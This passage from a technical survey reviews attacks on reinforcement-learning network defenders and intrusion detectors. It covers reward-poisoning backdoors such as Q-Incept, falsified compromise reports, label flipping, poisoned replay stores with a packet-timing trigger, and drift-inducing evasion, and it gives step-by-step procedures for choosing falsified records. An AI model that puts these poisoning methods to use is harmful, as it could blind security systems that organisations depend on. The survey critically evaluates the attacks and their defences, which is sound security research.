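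To estimate V(s′), the attacker waits until the agent has finished an episode, reads the complete record, and edits it before the agent learns from it. The attacker must therefore have broken into the computer where the agent trains, and be able to read the agent's actions and change its states and rewards. With that access, Rathbun and colleagues planted backdoors by altering less than 0.05% of the training steps. They tested the attack on agents for robot navigation, video games, driving and stock trading, but not on any for network defence.

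### A backdoor in a simulated network defender

The same researchers later found a weakness in their attack. Its false rewards can fall outside a task's normal range, and a one-line check can reject any that do. A reward of 41, for example, is impossible in many tasks. In one video game whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. Many learning programs also clip rewards automatically, which would undo the attack even if nobody had noticed it.

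The range of rewards in CAGE 2, the simulated network with 13 machines, is especially unfavorable to this attack. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) explains that an agent's score there never rises above 0, and reaches 0 only if the attacker gains no foothold and the agent never restores a machine. If a program clips the false rewards of 41 and 10 to a maximum of 0, waiting totals −40 and isolating totals −10, so the agent isolates, as it should.

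Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, designed an attack called Q-Incept that stays within the range of rewards already seen. It makes up for the smaller rewards by also changing which actions the agent appears to have taken:

1. The agent finishes an episode, and the training program stores its states, actions and rewards.
2. The attacker picks steps where the agent's action was much better or much worse than usual, using a separate Q-network trained on the same experience.
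3. The attacker adds the trigger to the state in each of those steps.
4. If the action was a good one, the attacker replaces it in the record with the action the backdoor should produce.
5. Steps that now show the attacker's action get the highest reward seen so far, and the others get the lowest.
6. The attacker adjusts the preceding reward to hide the change from ordinary states, as far as the permitted range allows, and the agent learns from the altered record.

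In the example, the agent isolates a machine, and later events are worth −10. The attacker changes "isolate" to "wait" in the record and adds the trigger. Waiting now appears to lead to events worth −10 instead of −40, so the attacker no longer needs a reward of 41 to make waiting attractive to the agent.

Rangi and colleagues had proved that an attacker can get around a fixed reward range by changing the agent's commands as well as its rewards. Q-Incept does something similar, but it changes only the record of each command, after the command has run. The agent's real commands still take effect during training, so the simulated network behaves normally.

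Rathbun and colleagues tested the three attacks on CAGE 2, keeping all false rewards within the range of rewards already seen. The agents were trained with PPO for 5 million steps, and the backdoor was meant to make them do nothing. The table shows how often a trained agent did nothing when the trigger appeared. The last column gives the score without the trigger for agents attacked with Q-Incept.

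| Steps falsified | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | Ordinary score after Q-Incept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 30% | 0% | 0% | −48.6 |
| 1% | 93% | 0.1% | 5.6% | −45.5 |
| 1.5% | 100% | 0.5% | 2.2% | −51.0 |
| 2% | 99% | 1.9% | 5.1% | −49.4 |

Each figure is the average of five training runs. The ordinary score at 0.5% is shown here as −48.6, from the paper's appendix, but the main table lists it as −44.2. The ordinary scores had standard deviations of 7 to 17 points, so an experiment of this size could easily miss a small loss in normal performance.

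The rewritten actions were essential. When Rathbun and colleagues left the actions unchanged but kept the rest of Q-Incept, the success rate at 1% stayed below 5%. By the end of training, the full attack was changing the action in about 87% of the steps it altered. On this task, false rewards within the normal range achieved very little by themselves, even when the attacker could choose which steps to alter and add a trigger.

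Altering 1% of a training run of 5 million steps still means changing about 50,000 records, each chosen with the whole episode in view. CAGE 2 was among the hardest of the seven tasks to attack. Q-Incept succeeded every time in all four video games, altering 0.3% of steps or fewer in three of them and 0.1% in the fourth. Rathbun and colleagues suspect that CAGE 2 is harder to attack because it has many actions and because doing nothing is nearly always a bad choice there.

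The trigger makes the result difficult to apply to a real network. Rathbun and colleagues added one bit to the agent's description of the network and set it to 1 only in falsified steps, so that the trigger could never coincide with an ordinary state. A real response agent has no such spare input, so an intruder would have to produce the trigger through something the detector reports, such as an unusual combination of alerts on several machines. If that combination also occurred in normal operation, the agent would receive true rewards for it, which would weaken the backdoor.

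The success rate also counts only the agent's choices, not what an intruder gains from them. An agent that does nothing for one step may recover on the next, so an intruder might have to keep the trigger in place for much of an attack. *Trident* (2026) measured damage directly but did not falsify rewards. It tested stronger attack strategies against already trained defenders in CAGE 4, a later challenge with several defending agents, and lowered one defender's average score from −202 to −2,084.

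*CybORG++* (2024) lists faults in the original CAGE 2 software: some of the defender's actions did not work as intended, only certain kinds of break-in reliably affected the reward, and the agent sometimes could not see a compromise. Bates and colleagues also point out an oddity in the scoring itself: the penalty for a compromised operational server is 1 point per step, the same as for a compromised enterprise machine, although an attacker on the server is much closer to causing the disruption that carries a 10-point penalty. A backdoored agent with a normal CAGE 2 score could therefore still defend the network differently from a clean one.

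In 2025, Rathbun and colleagues wrote that no existing defence could be immediately applied to this kind of attack. *PolicyGuard* (2026) has since proposed a check that runs while the agent is in use and is meant to recognise states that activate a backdoor.

The Daze attack in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* plants a backdoor without falsifying any rewards. The malicious simulator shows the agent a trigger. If the agent then takes the attacker's chosen action, the simulator continues as though the trigger had never appeared. Otherwise, it replaces the agent's actions with random ones for several steps, which usually leads to low rewards. Those rewards are correctly computed from what happened in the simulator, so a check of the reward program would find nothing wrong.

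## Experiments with false reports of compromised machines

The Melbourne researchers who flipped a learning defender's rewards also falsified the reports it received about whether its machines were compromised. The false reports did far more damage than the flipped rewards. Their two studies, from 2018 to 2020, are the most direct evidence that misleading feedback can make a response agent abandon correct actions. In both studies, the agent defended an emulated network while an attacker could change the detector's reports during training.

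### A defence of 32 machines

Han and colleagues built their first network in Mininet, a program that emulates networks on ordinary computers. The network had 32 machines and 48 links and was software-defined, meaning that a central program, the controller, sets how the switches direct traffic. The controller gave the agent a view of the whole network and carried out the agent's commands.

At each step the agent read 80 bits, one for each machine (clean or compromised) and one for each link (on or off). It then chose one of 68 actions: 32 isolated and patched a machine, 32 reconnected one, three moved the critical server, and one did nothing. The reward depended on whether the critical server was compromised, how many machines could still reach it, how many were compromised, whether the agent had moved the server, and whether the action was valid. Isolating a machine twice, for example, was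 invalid.

The intruder began with three machines and spread towards the critical server by a fixed rule, and it could not skip machines along the way. The detector caught 90% of compromises and raised no false alarms until the attacker interfered, so the agent had no reason to doubt a report of a compromise. A real detector raises many false alarms, which would have given the agent a reason to doubt such reports.

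Han and colleagues trained two kinds of agent, the double deep Q-network from the reward-flipping experiment and one that used asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), in which several copies of the agent explore at once and update a shared network. Without tampering, each agent learned to isolate four machines, though not the same four. A machine counted as preserved if it was clean and could still reach the critical server. The Q-network preserved 21 machines and the A3C agent preserved 20.

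### Choosing the false readings

At each training step, the attacker could add one false positive and one false negative to the report. In the basic white-box attack, the attacker could read the agent's neural network and chose the two machines as follows:

1. The agent acts, and the network moves to a new state.
2. The attacker finds the action that the agent ranks first in the true new state.
3. The attacker reverses the reading for one machine at a time and recalculates the Q-value of that action.
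4. The attacker picks the compromised machine and the clean machine whose reversals lower the Q-value most.
5. The agent receives the report with both readings reversed, and learns from it.

Suppose the agent's best action is to isolate machine 12, which is compromised. The Q-values below are invented to show the choice.

| Reading the attacker reverses | Type of false reading | Q-value of isolating machine 12 |
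|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.0 |
| Machine 12 appears clean | False negative | 0.7 |
| Machine 19 appears clean | False negative | 1.4 |
| Machine 18 appears compromised | False positive | 1.1 |
| Machine 23 appears compromised | False positive | 1.6 |

The attacker hides the intrusion on machine 12 and raises a false alarm about machine 18. Against the A3C agent, the attacker lowers the probability of the best action instead of its Q-value.

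This search is quick, because it needs only 32 calculations per step, but it can miss the worst combination of reversals because it tests each one separately. A lower Q-value also does not guarantee a lower rank, because the same false report changes the Q-values of all the other actions.

Suppose the search succeeds here and, given the false report, the agent assigns its highest Q-value, 1.2, to isolating machine 18. The agent then isolates a healthy machine while the intruder keeps operating from machine 12. The agent also loses a chance to learn what isolating machine 12 would have achieved.

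The false report also lowers the estimate for the response before that one. If that earlier response earned a reward of 0.8 and γ is 0.9, the learner's new estimate with a true report would be 0.8 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 2.6. With the false report, it would be 0.8 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.88, even though the reward was correct. One false alarm and one hidden intrusion leave the number of apparently compromised machines unchanged, so a reward based on that number need not change.

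These false readings may have done so much more damage than flipped rewards because they distort the agent's view of the network, while flipped rewards leave it accurate. Only two of the 32 machine reports, about 6%, were false, but the attacker could aim the false ones at the best response in every experience.

### How far the defence fell

The unlimited white-box attack cut the average number of preserved machines from 21 to 3.3 for the Q-network and from 20 to 4.9 for the A3C agent. Han and colleagues repeated each set of experiments 15 to 25 times, so differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

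This attack allowed the intruder to falsify any machine's report, which Han and colleagues considered impractical. They therefore counted how often the intruder had falsified each machine's report and limited later attacks to the most frequent targets, two for false positives and two for false negatives. For the Q-network, they excluded one frequent target because otherwise both false positives would have been on machines next to the critical server.

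The restricted attacks did less damage, but the agents still preserved fewer than half as many machines as they did without an attack. Restricting the false negatives weakened the attack more than restricting the false positives did.

In another version, the attacker knew the whole sequence of best actions and tried to keep the agent from following it. This worked better than attacking whichever action the agent currently ranked first, especially against the Q-network. Han and colleagues also tried pushing the agent towards a particular wrong action, which worked less well. This fits the earlier file server calculation, in which lowering the estimate for the correct response did more lasting harm than raising the estimate for a wrong one.

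The black-box attacks, in which the attacker could not see the agent's weights, were almost as effective as the white-box ones. The attacker trained a surrogate model and used it to choose the false readings. The surrogate could have a different number of layers from the agent or use a different learning algorithm. Keeping the agent's weights secret would therefore have provided little protection.

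A black-box attacker in this study still had a lot of information and access. The surrogate trained on the complete layout of the network, and the attacker could change the target's reports during training. The short lists of machines to falsify also appear to come from the earlier white-box runs, which a real outsider could not have carried out.

Han and colleagues also limited the attack to the first three steps of each training episode. The attack was weaker but still effective. Each agent's complete defence consisted of only four isolations, so an attack on three steps still interfered with most of the decisions that mattered.

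Han and colleagues attribute the losses to corrupted training, but they do not describe a separate test in which the trained agent received accurate reports. If the false reports continued while they counted the preserved machines, some of the damage came from deceiving the agent during the count. An agent that was only deceived would recover as soon as its reports were accurate again.

### A larger network, seen in part

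An intruder rarely knows the whole network, so Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019) gave the attacker only partial knowledge of it in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*. They presented the final version at a conference in 2020. The new network had 100 machines and 172 links. The attacker knew 34 machines and 46 links in one setup, and 51 machines and 80 links in the other. The defender still monitored the whole network, through a detector with the same 90% detection rate.

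The reward at step t was −1 if the critical server was compromised or the action was invalid. Otherwise it was

r_t = 1 − α (U_t / N) βᵗ − C_t r_c βᵗ − M_t r_m

- U_t is the number of machines that cannot reach the critical server, and N is the total number of machines.
- C_t is the number of machines newly compromised at this step, and r_c is the penalty for each.
- M_t is 1 if the agent has just moved the critical server and 0 if not, and r_m is the cost of moving it.
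- α sets the weight of lost connections. β, which is at least 1, makes the first two penalties grow with time, so that the agent learns to finish its defence quickly.

As an example, suppose α = 1, β = 1.1 and r_c = 0.1, with ten machines cut off and one newly compromised, and the server is not moved. At step 0 the reward is 1 − 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.80. At step 5 each penalty is 1.61 times as large, and the reward is about 0.68. A false negative that hid the new compromise would raise the reward by 0.10 at step 0 and by 0.16 at step 5, so the same error distorts the reward more later in the episode.

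Without tampering, the best policy preserved 92 of the 100 machines in the first setup by isolating four. In the second setup, it preserved 82 by isolating five. The intruder could spread only along links it knew about, so an intruder that knew more links was harder to contain.

The attacker chose the false readings using a surrogate model, a double deep Q-network trained on the part of the network it could see. It used this surrogate against both a Q-network and an A3C agent. The attacker could raise false alarms about only four, six or eight machines and hide intrusions on only two. At each step it could add one or two false readings of each kind.

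These attacks often caused the defender to lose the critical server or to preserve fewer machines. They generally did more damage in the second setup, which Han and colleagues attribute to its larger map making the attacker's surrogate model more like the defender's. The strongest attack, with eight machines available for false alarms and two false readings of each kind per step, made the defender lose the critical server in almost every run.

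More false readings per step did not always help the attacker. With six machines available for false alarms, one false reading of each kind per step did more damage than two of each. Han and colleagues explain that the slower pace let the attacker corrupt more of the training steps, presumably because the available machines lasted longer.

The size of the network makes this result stronger than the first, but the attack was not entirely black-box. Han and colleagues found the most useful machines to falsify by first running the attack without limiting which machines it could choose. The resulting lists differed between the Q-network and the A3C agent, even though the attacker used the same type of surrogate against both, which suggests that the trial runs involved the target agents. An intruder would have had to test the attack on the defender's agent during training, or guess which machines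 to falsify.

The detector's random errors did far less harm than deliberately chosen ones. Lowering the detection rate to as little as 75% made no obvious difference to the results. A test with only random errors would therefore have greatly underestimated the danger from chosen ones.

### Attempts to undo the damage

The first study included a simple defence for the Q-network. Whenever the agent took the action it ranked first and received a positive reward, the training program raised that reward by 5%, up to a maximum of 1:

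r′ = min(1, 1.05 r)

Han and colleagues reasoned that the agent's preferred action was probably still correct when the attack began, so extra reward would help the agent keep choosing it. The defence made training much less vulnerable to the restricted white-box attack. They called the result preliminary, and in the second study they reported that the method did not work well on the larger network.

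One reason may be that the increase can offset only a small loss. It raises a reward of 0.6 to 0.63, whereas the false report in the example above lowered the estimate for the earlier response by 0.72. The increase also goes to whichever action currently ranks first, so once the attacker has put a wrong action at the top, the defence reinforces the mistake whenever that action earns a positive reward.

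For the second study, Han and colleagues designed an *inversion defence*, which tries to find the false readings and reverse them before the agent learns from the report. It runs the attacker's search backwards:

1. The training program finds the action that ranks first in the report it received.
2. It reverses the reading for each of the 100 machines in turn and recalculates the Q-value of that action.
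3. It keeps the reversals that raise the Q-value most, up to an assumed number of false positives and false negatives.
4. The agent learns from the corrected report, either alone or together with the original.

Against the strongest attack, this defence cut the share of runs in which the defender lost the critical server from almost 100% to less than 30% on average. The attacker added two false readings of each kind per step, and the defence helped whether the defender assumed one, two or three of each. The defender also didn't need to know which machines the attacker could see or falsify readings for.

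The method is weak at its first step because the attacker starts from the action that ranks first in the true report, while the defender has only the false report. If the false readings have already put a wrong action first, the defender's search looks for corrections that make that action appear even better. In the earlier example, the agent would start from "isolate machine 18" and would be unlikely to discover that the machine was clean. The defence should work best when the right action still ranks first but with a reduced Q-value. It may fail when a wrong action ranks first, which could account for some of the remaining losses.

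The defence also alters reports that are already accurate. To measure the harm, Han and colleagues ran it without an attack while the defender assumed two false readings of each kind. In most runs the agent still learned the best actions. When the Q-network did not, it preserved only one fewer machine.

The main drawback is slower training, because the program has to test all 100 machines for every experience, whereas the attacker tests at most ten. Han and colleagues say the slowdown is significant but don't give a figure. They suggest checking only the machines whose false readings do the most damage, which would require the defender to know which those are.

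An earlier version of the second study includes another defence, which compresses the reports. Before learning begins, the agent takes random actions, and the training program uses the data to build a mapping from the full report to a shorter list of numbers. The agent then learns only from that list. The attacker does not know the mapping, so false readings chosen to mislead a model that uses the full report may have little effect on the shorter list.

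Han and colleagues found that this defence stopped most of the later calculated attacks if the attacker had chosen false readings at random while the program was building the mapping. But if the attacker chose the readings carefully from the start, they corrupted the mapping and the defence failed. Tashman and Cherkaoui's filter for wireless rewards also depends on an initial period without tampering.

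Neither study tested its defences against an attacker who knew about them. Such an attacker could look for false readings that survive the inversion, for example by simulating the defender's search before choosing which machines to falsify. In the first study, Han and colleagues noted that many defences for other kinds of machine learning had failed once attackers took them into account. The inversion defence's figure of less than 30% therefore comes from tests against an attacker who did not try to get around it.

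### A partial replication in 2023

Borchjes, Nyirenda and Leenen (2023) came closest to a replication in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Security in Software Defined Networks*. They applied the first Melbourne study's method of choosing false readings to an emulated network of 32 machines and gave the attacker white-box access. They left out reward flipping because the Melbourne team had found it had little effect.

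Their intruder was also a learning agent, unlike the one in Melbourne. In their game, the intruder tried to reach a flag on the critical server, while the defender tried to isolate the intruder or hold out until time ran out. One agent was a double deep Q-network. The other, called N2D, starts with a memory of past successes that it can use immediately, then switches to a deep Q-network after the first 20% of turns.

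*Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning in Software-Defined Networks* (2022), an earlier comparison by the same researchers, found no statistically significant difference between the two algorithms. The defender won every game in that comparison, so for the new experiment the researchers let the intruder see the whole network. They played ten games of each length, with and without false readings. The table shows how many games the defender won.

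| Maximum turns | Q-network defends, accurate readings | Q-network defends, false readings | N2D defends, accurate readings | N2D defends, false readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| 50,000 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 500,000 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The false readings seem to have hurt the Q-network in the longer games, while N2D won about as often as before. Borchjes and colleagues conclude that N2D is more resilient. In the longest games, however, N2D took longer to win with the false readings, an average of 15,593 turns instead of 9,534, and it lost most of those games even with accurate readings.

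Ten games are too few to support a firm conclusion. If false readings had no effect, a gap as large as the one between five wins and one would still occur about one time in seven. Pooling the two longer sets gives 8 wins in 20 with accurate readings and 2 in 20 with false ones, a gap that would occur by chance about one time in 15. That estimate is valid only if the games were independent, which they may not have been, because the agents learn as they play.

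The paper also contains errors that make the results harder to trust. For the shortest games with false readings, the ten game lengths are identical whichever agent was defending. Separate games would almost never match this way, so one set was probably copied by mistake. The printed instructions for the attack mix up the lists of false positives and false negatives. Followed literally, they would leave every reading unchanged, though the program actually used may well have been correct.

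At best, the experiment supports the direction of the Melbourne result but not its size. It measured games won instead of machines preserved, and it tested neither the attack on the 100-machine network nor the inversion defence.

### The untampered defence as a yardstick

The Melbourne agents learned to stop one predictable intruder, so their scores without tampering may overstate how well they would have defended a real network. Later tests in other simulators suggest that the overstatement could be large, although those tests attacked defenders that had already been trained and did not corrupt the training itself.

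In *The Art of Digital Deception*, a master's thesis at Edinburgh, Meijer (2024) trained an attacking agent against a fixed defender in CybORG, the simulator behind the CAGE challenges. The attacker could not access the defender's model and could influence the defender only by acting on the network. The defender did well against the scripted attackers included with the simulator, but its ability to protect the operational server fell by more than 40% against the trained attacker.

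In *Trident*, a language model planned attacks, a second model turned the plans into programs, and the first model learned from how well the attacks worked. The attacker learned, for example, to avoid decoys. These attacks worsened the scores of four CAGE 4 defenders by 628% on average compared with the usual scripted attacker. The paper cites a 2026 review by McFadden and colleagues that lists the use of a fixed attacker among the most common flaws in how researchers evaluate such defenders.

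An intruder who can beat a defender this way may not need to corrupt its training. The fall from 21 machines to 3.3 in the Melbourne results therefore measures the harm to a policy that suited one intruder. Nobody has measured how much false readings would add to an agent's losses against an intruder who adapts.

The Melbourne agents also treated each report as true. Neither study tested an agent like Hammar and Stadler's, which weighs each new observation against its earlier belief and might be harder to mislead with a single false report.

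### Which readings an intruder could falsify

*Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* (2021) calls direct tampering with observations unrealistic in network defence, because defenders can use cryptography and other means to protect the integrity of the logs, databases and network data they learn from. It notes that earlier work on software-defined networks had assumed an attacker who could change rewards or observations directly.

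The objection applies more to false positives than to false negatives. A false negative always concerns a machine that the intruder has already compromised. Cryptography cannot verify that a sensor on such a machine recorded the truth, even if it verifies that nobody altered the report on its way to the log.

A false positive is a report that a clean machine is compromised, and the intruder does not control a clean machine's sensor. In the restricted attacks of the first Melbourne study, the attacker had to make two clean machines appear compromised at the step when the false alarm would do the most harm.

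A realistic intruder might therefore be able to hide all the machines it has compromised but raise false alarms about only a few others. The closest test in the first study limited false positives but not false negatives. That attack was weaker than the unlimited one but stronger than the one with both limits. Every version combined the two kinds of false reading, so the results do not show how much an intruder could achieve by hiding alone.

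*Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* proposes studying intruders who bias what the defender observes through their actions on compromised machines, without editing any data. *Network Defense is Not a Game* (2021) reports an early experiment of this kind on a ten-machine network, where simple deceptive behaviour degraded a learned defence.

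## Misleading the system through labels and ordinary traffic

An attacker who cannot tamper with the sensors or the reward program can still affect what a defender learns, either by getting records mislabelled or by behaving differently on the network. Most experiments on this study detectors, several of which do not use reinforcement learning.

### How a wrong label becomes a wrong reward

A detector such as Maliha and Atiquzzaman's earns its reward by agreeing with the label, even if the label is wrong. Suppose the reward is +2 for flagging an attack, −2 for missing one, +1 for passing harmless traffic and −1 for a false alarm. If someone relabels an attack as harmless, the rewards for that record become:

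| Verdict on the attack | Reward with the true label | Reward with the false label |
|---|---|---|
| "Attack" | +2 | −1 |
| "Harmless" | −2 | +1 |

If a share f of one kind of attack carries the false label, and the verdict does not affect later rewards, the two verdicts earn on average

"Attack": 2(1 − f) − f = 2 − 3f

"Harmless": −2(1 − f) + f = −2 + 3f

The correct verdict ranks first until f reaches two thirds. For harmless traffic relabelled as an attack, the same calculation gives a limit of one third. Penalising missed attacks more than false alarms therefore makes it harder for an attacker to train the detector to miss attacks, but easier to train it to raise false alarms. With equal rewards and penalties, both limits are one half. Each limit is a share of one kind of traffic, so an attacker who wants the detector to miss one rare attack may need to relabel only a few records.

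Sedar, Kalalas and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments*, flipped labels in the training data of a detector that does use reinforcement learning. Connected vehicles broadcast their position, speed and heading, and a misbehaving vehicle broadcasts false values. In this study, roadside units collected the messages, and a deep Q-network in each unit classified them as genuine or false. As in the example above, the penalty for missing a false message was larger than for a false alarm. The messages came from a public simulated dataset in which 30% of the vehicles misbehave.

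In the label-flipping attack, an insider with access to one unit's training data picked 5% of the misbehaving vehicles at random and relabelled their messages as genuine. Sedar and colleagues compared this with a *policy induction* attack by an outsider who knew the reward rule but not the detector's design or weights, and who could alter the readings before they reached the detector. The outsider first trained a network on reversed rewards so that it learned the wrong classifications, then used replicas of the detector to compute small changes to the readings that would push the detector towards those classifications.

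Both attacks greatly lowered the reward that the poisoned unit earned over 500 training episodes, and policy induction lowered it more. Policy induction had an advantage in this comparison because it altered readings at every training step, while label flipping affected only one misbehaving vehicle in twenty.

Sedar and colleagues show the damage to the poisoned unit only as reward curves, so it is hard to tell how many false messages it went on to miss. By the arithmetic above, a 5% share spread evenly over all kinds of misbehaviour would be far too small to reverse a verdict. Their detection figures are for a different unit, which borrowed experience from three others, one of them poisoned. They report its F-score, which reflects both missed messages and false alarms. Against vehicles that broadcast random positions, the score was 0.988 when the label-flipped unit contributed and 0.987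 when only clean units did.

The borrowing unit ran each source's policy on its own data, scaled the results from 0 for the worst source to 1 for the best, and accepted sources above a threshold. The poisoned units passed at a threshold of 0.5. Under the published formula, this could happen only if they outscored at least one clean unit. Either the poisoning did less harm than the reward curves suggest, or the program used a different formula.

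### Corrupting the examples a detector keeps

A detector trained on new attacks tends to forget old ones. One remedy is to store some old examples and mix them into every later update. However, a false label in the store can then do repeated damage, like a false reward in a replay memory.

*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage in a detector trained by supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning. The researchers divided the CICIDS2017 dataset into four stages. The detector learned harmless traffic and one attack type in the first stage, then two new attack types in each later stage. After each stage, it stored 1%, 5% or 10% of the records of every class learned so far.

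The attacker could edit the stored records but could not see or change the detector's weights. In one attack, every stored record got a wrong label chosen at random. In another, the attacker planted a backdoor by altering the timing between packets in some stored records and labelling them harmless. The table shows the results after the last stage. Macro-F1 averages the F-score over all eight classes, so a rare type of attack counts as much as harmless traffic.

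| Stored examples | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9995 | 0.9957 |
| 1% of records stored, every label false | 0.0053 | 0.2074 |
| None stored | 0.0052 | 0.0014 |
| Backdoor, 1% of records stored | 0.9992 | 0.9679 |
| Backdoor, 10% of records stored | 0.9776 | 0.8933 |

The first attack falsified every label in the store. Ariffin and colleagues describe the result as a collapse "at a 1% budget", but this understates the attack because the 1% is the size of the store. By the last stage, the detector was training on about 3,500 new records and 6,800 stored ones, so roughly two thirds of its training data had false labels, and it had no correctly labelled examples of any earlier class. Nobody has tested how much of the store an attacker would have to falsify to do serious harm.

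This attack lowers accuracy about as much as deleting all the stored examples would. The last two attack types make up 0.52% of the test records, so the accuracy in both cases is consistent with a detector that classifies those records correctly and nearly all others incorrectly.

The order of the training data also helped the attacker. Harmless traffic appeared only in the first stage, whereas a deployed detector receives it every day. Correctly labelled harmless records in the later stages would probably have offset some of the false ones. Ariffin and colleagues built a second version of the test with harmless traffic in every stage, but did not run the attacks on it.

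The backdoor is the more worrying result, because overall accuracy hardly changed. In six of nine measurements, the detector passed an estimated 95% to 100% of attack records that carried the timing pattern. The other three estimates exceeded 100%, which is impossible. Ariffin and colleagues attribute these to their method, which sometimes counted errors from an earlier round and sometimes was distorted by a very small sample. An intruder could produce this trigger on a real network by spacing packets differently, unlike the artificial extra bit in the CAGE 2 backdoor. The attacker would still need write access to the stored records or to the process that labels them.

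### Floods of false reports

Few people in a company can label alerts, but every web mail user can report a message as spam or "not spam", and the filter learns from these reports. Spammers have exploited this for at least fifteen years. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, described spammers who used bots to control many compromised mail accounts and report their own spam as legitimate.

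Gmail has had the same problem. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) wrote that advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead its filter. Google recorded at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say how many reports each attempt involved or whether any changed how the filter classified mail.

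An attacker may need to control only a small share of the training data. In a 2008 laboratory attack on a different filter, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter, useless while controlling 1% of its training messages. They could also stop a victim from receiving particular e-mails.

These accounts show that attackers falsify feedback on working systems when it is easy to do so, although none describes a filter trained by reinforcement learning. A spammer needs only mail accounts, whereas an intruder who wanted to falsify feedback to a company's detector would have to take over an analyst's account or mislead the analyst. A security vendor that retrained one detector on verdicts from thousands of customers might be more exposed, particularly if anyone could sign up as a customer.

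### Traffic that forces a detector to retrain

An attacker can change what a detector learns even if every label is right. In the oldest method, often called "boiling frog" poisoning, the attacker increases malicious activity slowly enough that an anomaly-based detector adds it to its profile of normal activity. Suppose a detector compares each week's traffic with the previous week's and raises an alert if it has grown by more than 50%. An attacker whose traffic grows by 40% a week never triggers the alert, although the volume nearly quadruples in four weeks (1.4⁴ ≈ 3.8).

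Early programs that wrote attack signatures automatically had a related weakness. An attacker could send them fake attacks padded with text that also occurs in harmless traffic. The programs might then write signatures that blocked legitimate users or missed the real attack. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) surveyed and classified attacks on security systems that learn. They argued that attackers exploit the same ability to adapt that makes machine learning useful in security.

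More recent experiments let the attacker learn too. In *Adapting Under Fire*, Rivas, Saika and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker by reinforcement learning to alter packets until a detector passed them as harmless. The detector itself was a set of decision trees trained by supervised learning. A second reinforcement learning agent, the defender, chose how to retrain it from four methods:

- *Online learning* used a small random sample of the latest traffic, with labels.
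- *Active learning* asked for labels on the records the detector was least sure about.
- *Continual learning* combined typical records with uncertain ones.
- *Pseudo-labelling* treated the detector's own confident verdicts as if they were true labels.

The defender received a reward of 10 if the detector's accuracy on test data was above a set threshold. Otherwise its reward was

50 × (change in accuracy) − 10 × (share of the training data used)

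Online and active learning earned the highest average rewards, 0.15 and 0.22. Pseudo-labelling averaged −4.66, and the defender used it less over time. This is expected, because a detector that has just been fooled will confidently label the attack as harmless and then train on the mistake.

Rivas and colleagues report that small samples were often enough for retraining. Two or three rounds, with 25 to 30 records per round, raised accuracy by 30%, and random samples of as few as 20 could work well. The results against a continuing attack were mixed. On CICIDS2017, the detector's accuracy under attack was 64% to 69% before the defender responded and 76% to 78% afterwards. On a dataset of traffic from smart home devices, retraining did not help. Accuracy under attack, averaged over the classes, was 68% to 70% before the response and 66% to 68% after it. The detector also began the second attack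 with lower accuracy, 80% to 86% instead of 93% to 98%.

All the labels in this experiment were correct except the detector's own pseudo-labels. False labels could make a small sample risky. If analysts mislabel 10% of the records an attacker sends them, a random sample of 20 such records contains two wrong labels on average, but about one sample in 23 contains five or more. A detector that retrains every hour would draw a sample that bad about once a day.

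False labels in the test data would also corrupt the defender's reward. Suppose retraining on 1% of the data raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, still below the threshold. The true reward is 5 − 0.1 = 4.9. If wrong labels make accuracy appear to fall to 68%, the reward is −1 − 0.1 = −1.1, and the defender learns to avoid a method that improved accuracy.

A year later, in *Contrastive Adversarial Agents for Intentional Drift Induction in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Rivas and Piplai (2026) used several attackers in turn. Each attacker earned extra reward for altering packets differently from the others. After each attack, the same kind of defender as before chose how to retrain the detector. The table shows the detector's accuracy with four attackers.

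| Attacker | Before the attack | After the attack | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99.0% | 89.0% | 98.5% |
| Second | 96.2% | 34.8% | 92.2% |
| Third | 99.5% | 7.4% | 88.0% |
| Fourth | 94.5% | 4.3% | 92.4% |

Rivas and Piplai attribute the falling accuracy to the variety of methods, since retraining against one attacker leaves the detector open to the next. But in another of their tests, accuracy fell to 88.8%, then 31.5%, then 4.8% when a single attacker struck three times in a row, with retraining in between. That decline was about as steep as the one with several attackers, so the number of rounds may matter more than the variety. They also describe a penalty for large changes to a packet but no check that the altered packets would still work as attacks.

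These attacks are repeated evasion. They control when the detector has to retrain and on what data, but they don't teach it anything false. The harm depends heavily on how long the defender takes to respond. Rivas and colleagues give the example of a financial company whose analysts label malicious packets hours late, after noticing a rise in failed transactions. If labels take six hours and the attacker changes method every eight, the detector works at reduced accuracy three quarters of the time.

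Rivas and colleagues treat this delay as a normal working condition and do not test an attacker who lengthens it on purpose. Delay would be especially harmful if the system counted every record as harmless until an analyst objected, because every unreviewed attack would then have a false label. If a detector with the +2, −2, +1 and −1 rewards trained on the last six hours of traffic, and analysts' labels took five hours to arrive, five sixths of the attacks in its training data would still count as harmless. That is above the two-thirds limit, so the detector would learn to pass them. An intruder could lengthen the delay by stealing passwords and waiting to use them, because analysts would have little reason to review the theft until the passwords were used.

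### Intruders who go quiet

A response agent judges its actions partly by what the intruder does next, and the intruder can choose what that is. In the office workstation example, isolating the machine cost 1, each step with an active intruder cost 10, and γ was 0.9. Suppose the intruder stops all activity whenever the agent responds to a "compromised" report by waiting. The sensors correctly record no activity, the agent receives a reward of 0, and the next report is "clean". If isolation also leads to a "clean" report, the Q-values for a compromised machine become

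Waiting: 0 + 0.9 V(clean)

Isolating: −1 + 0.9 V(clean)

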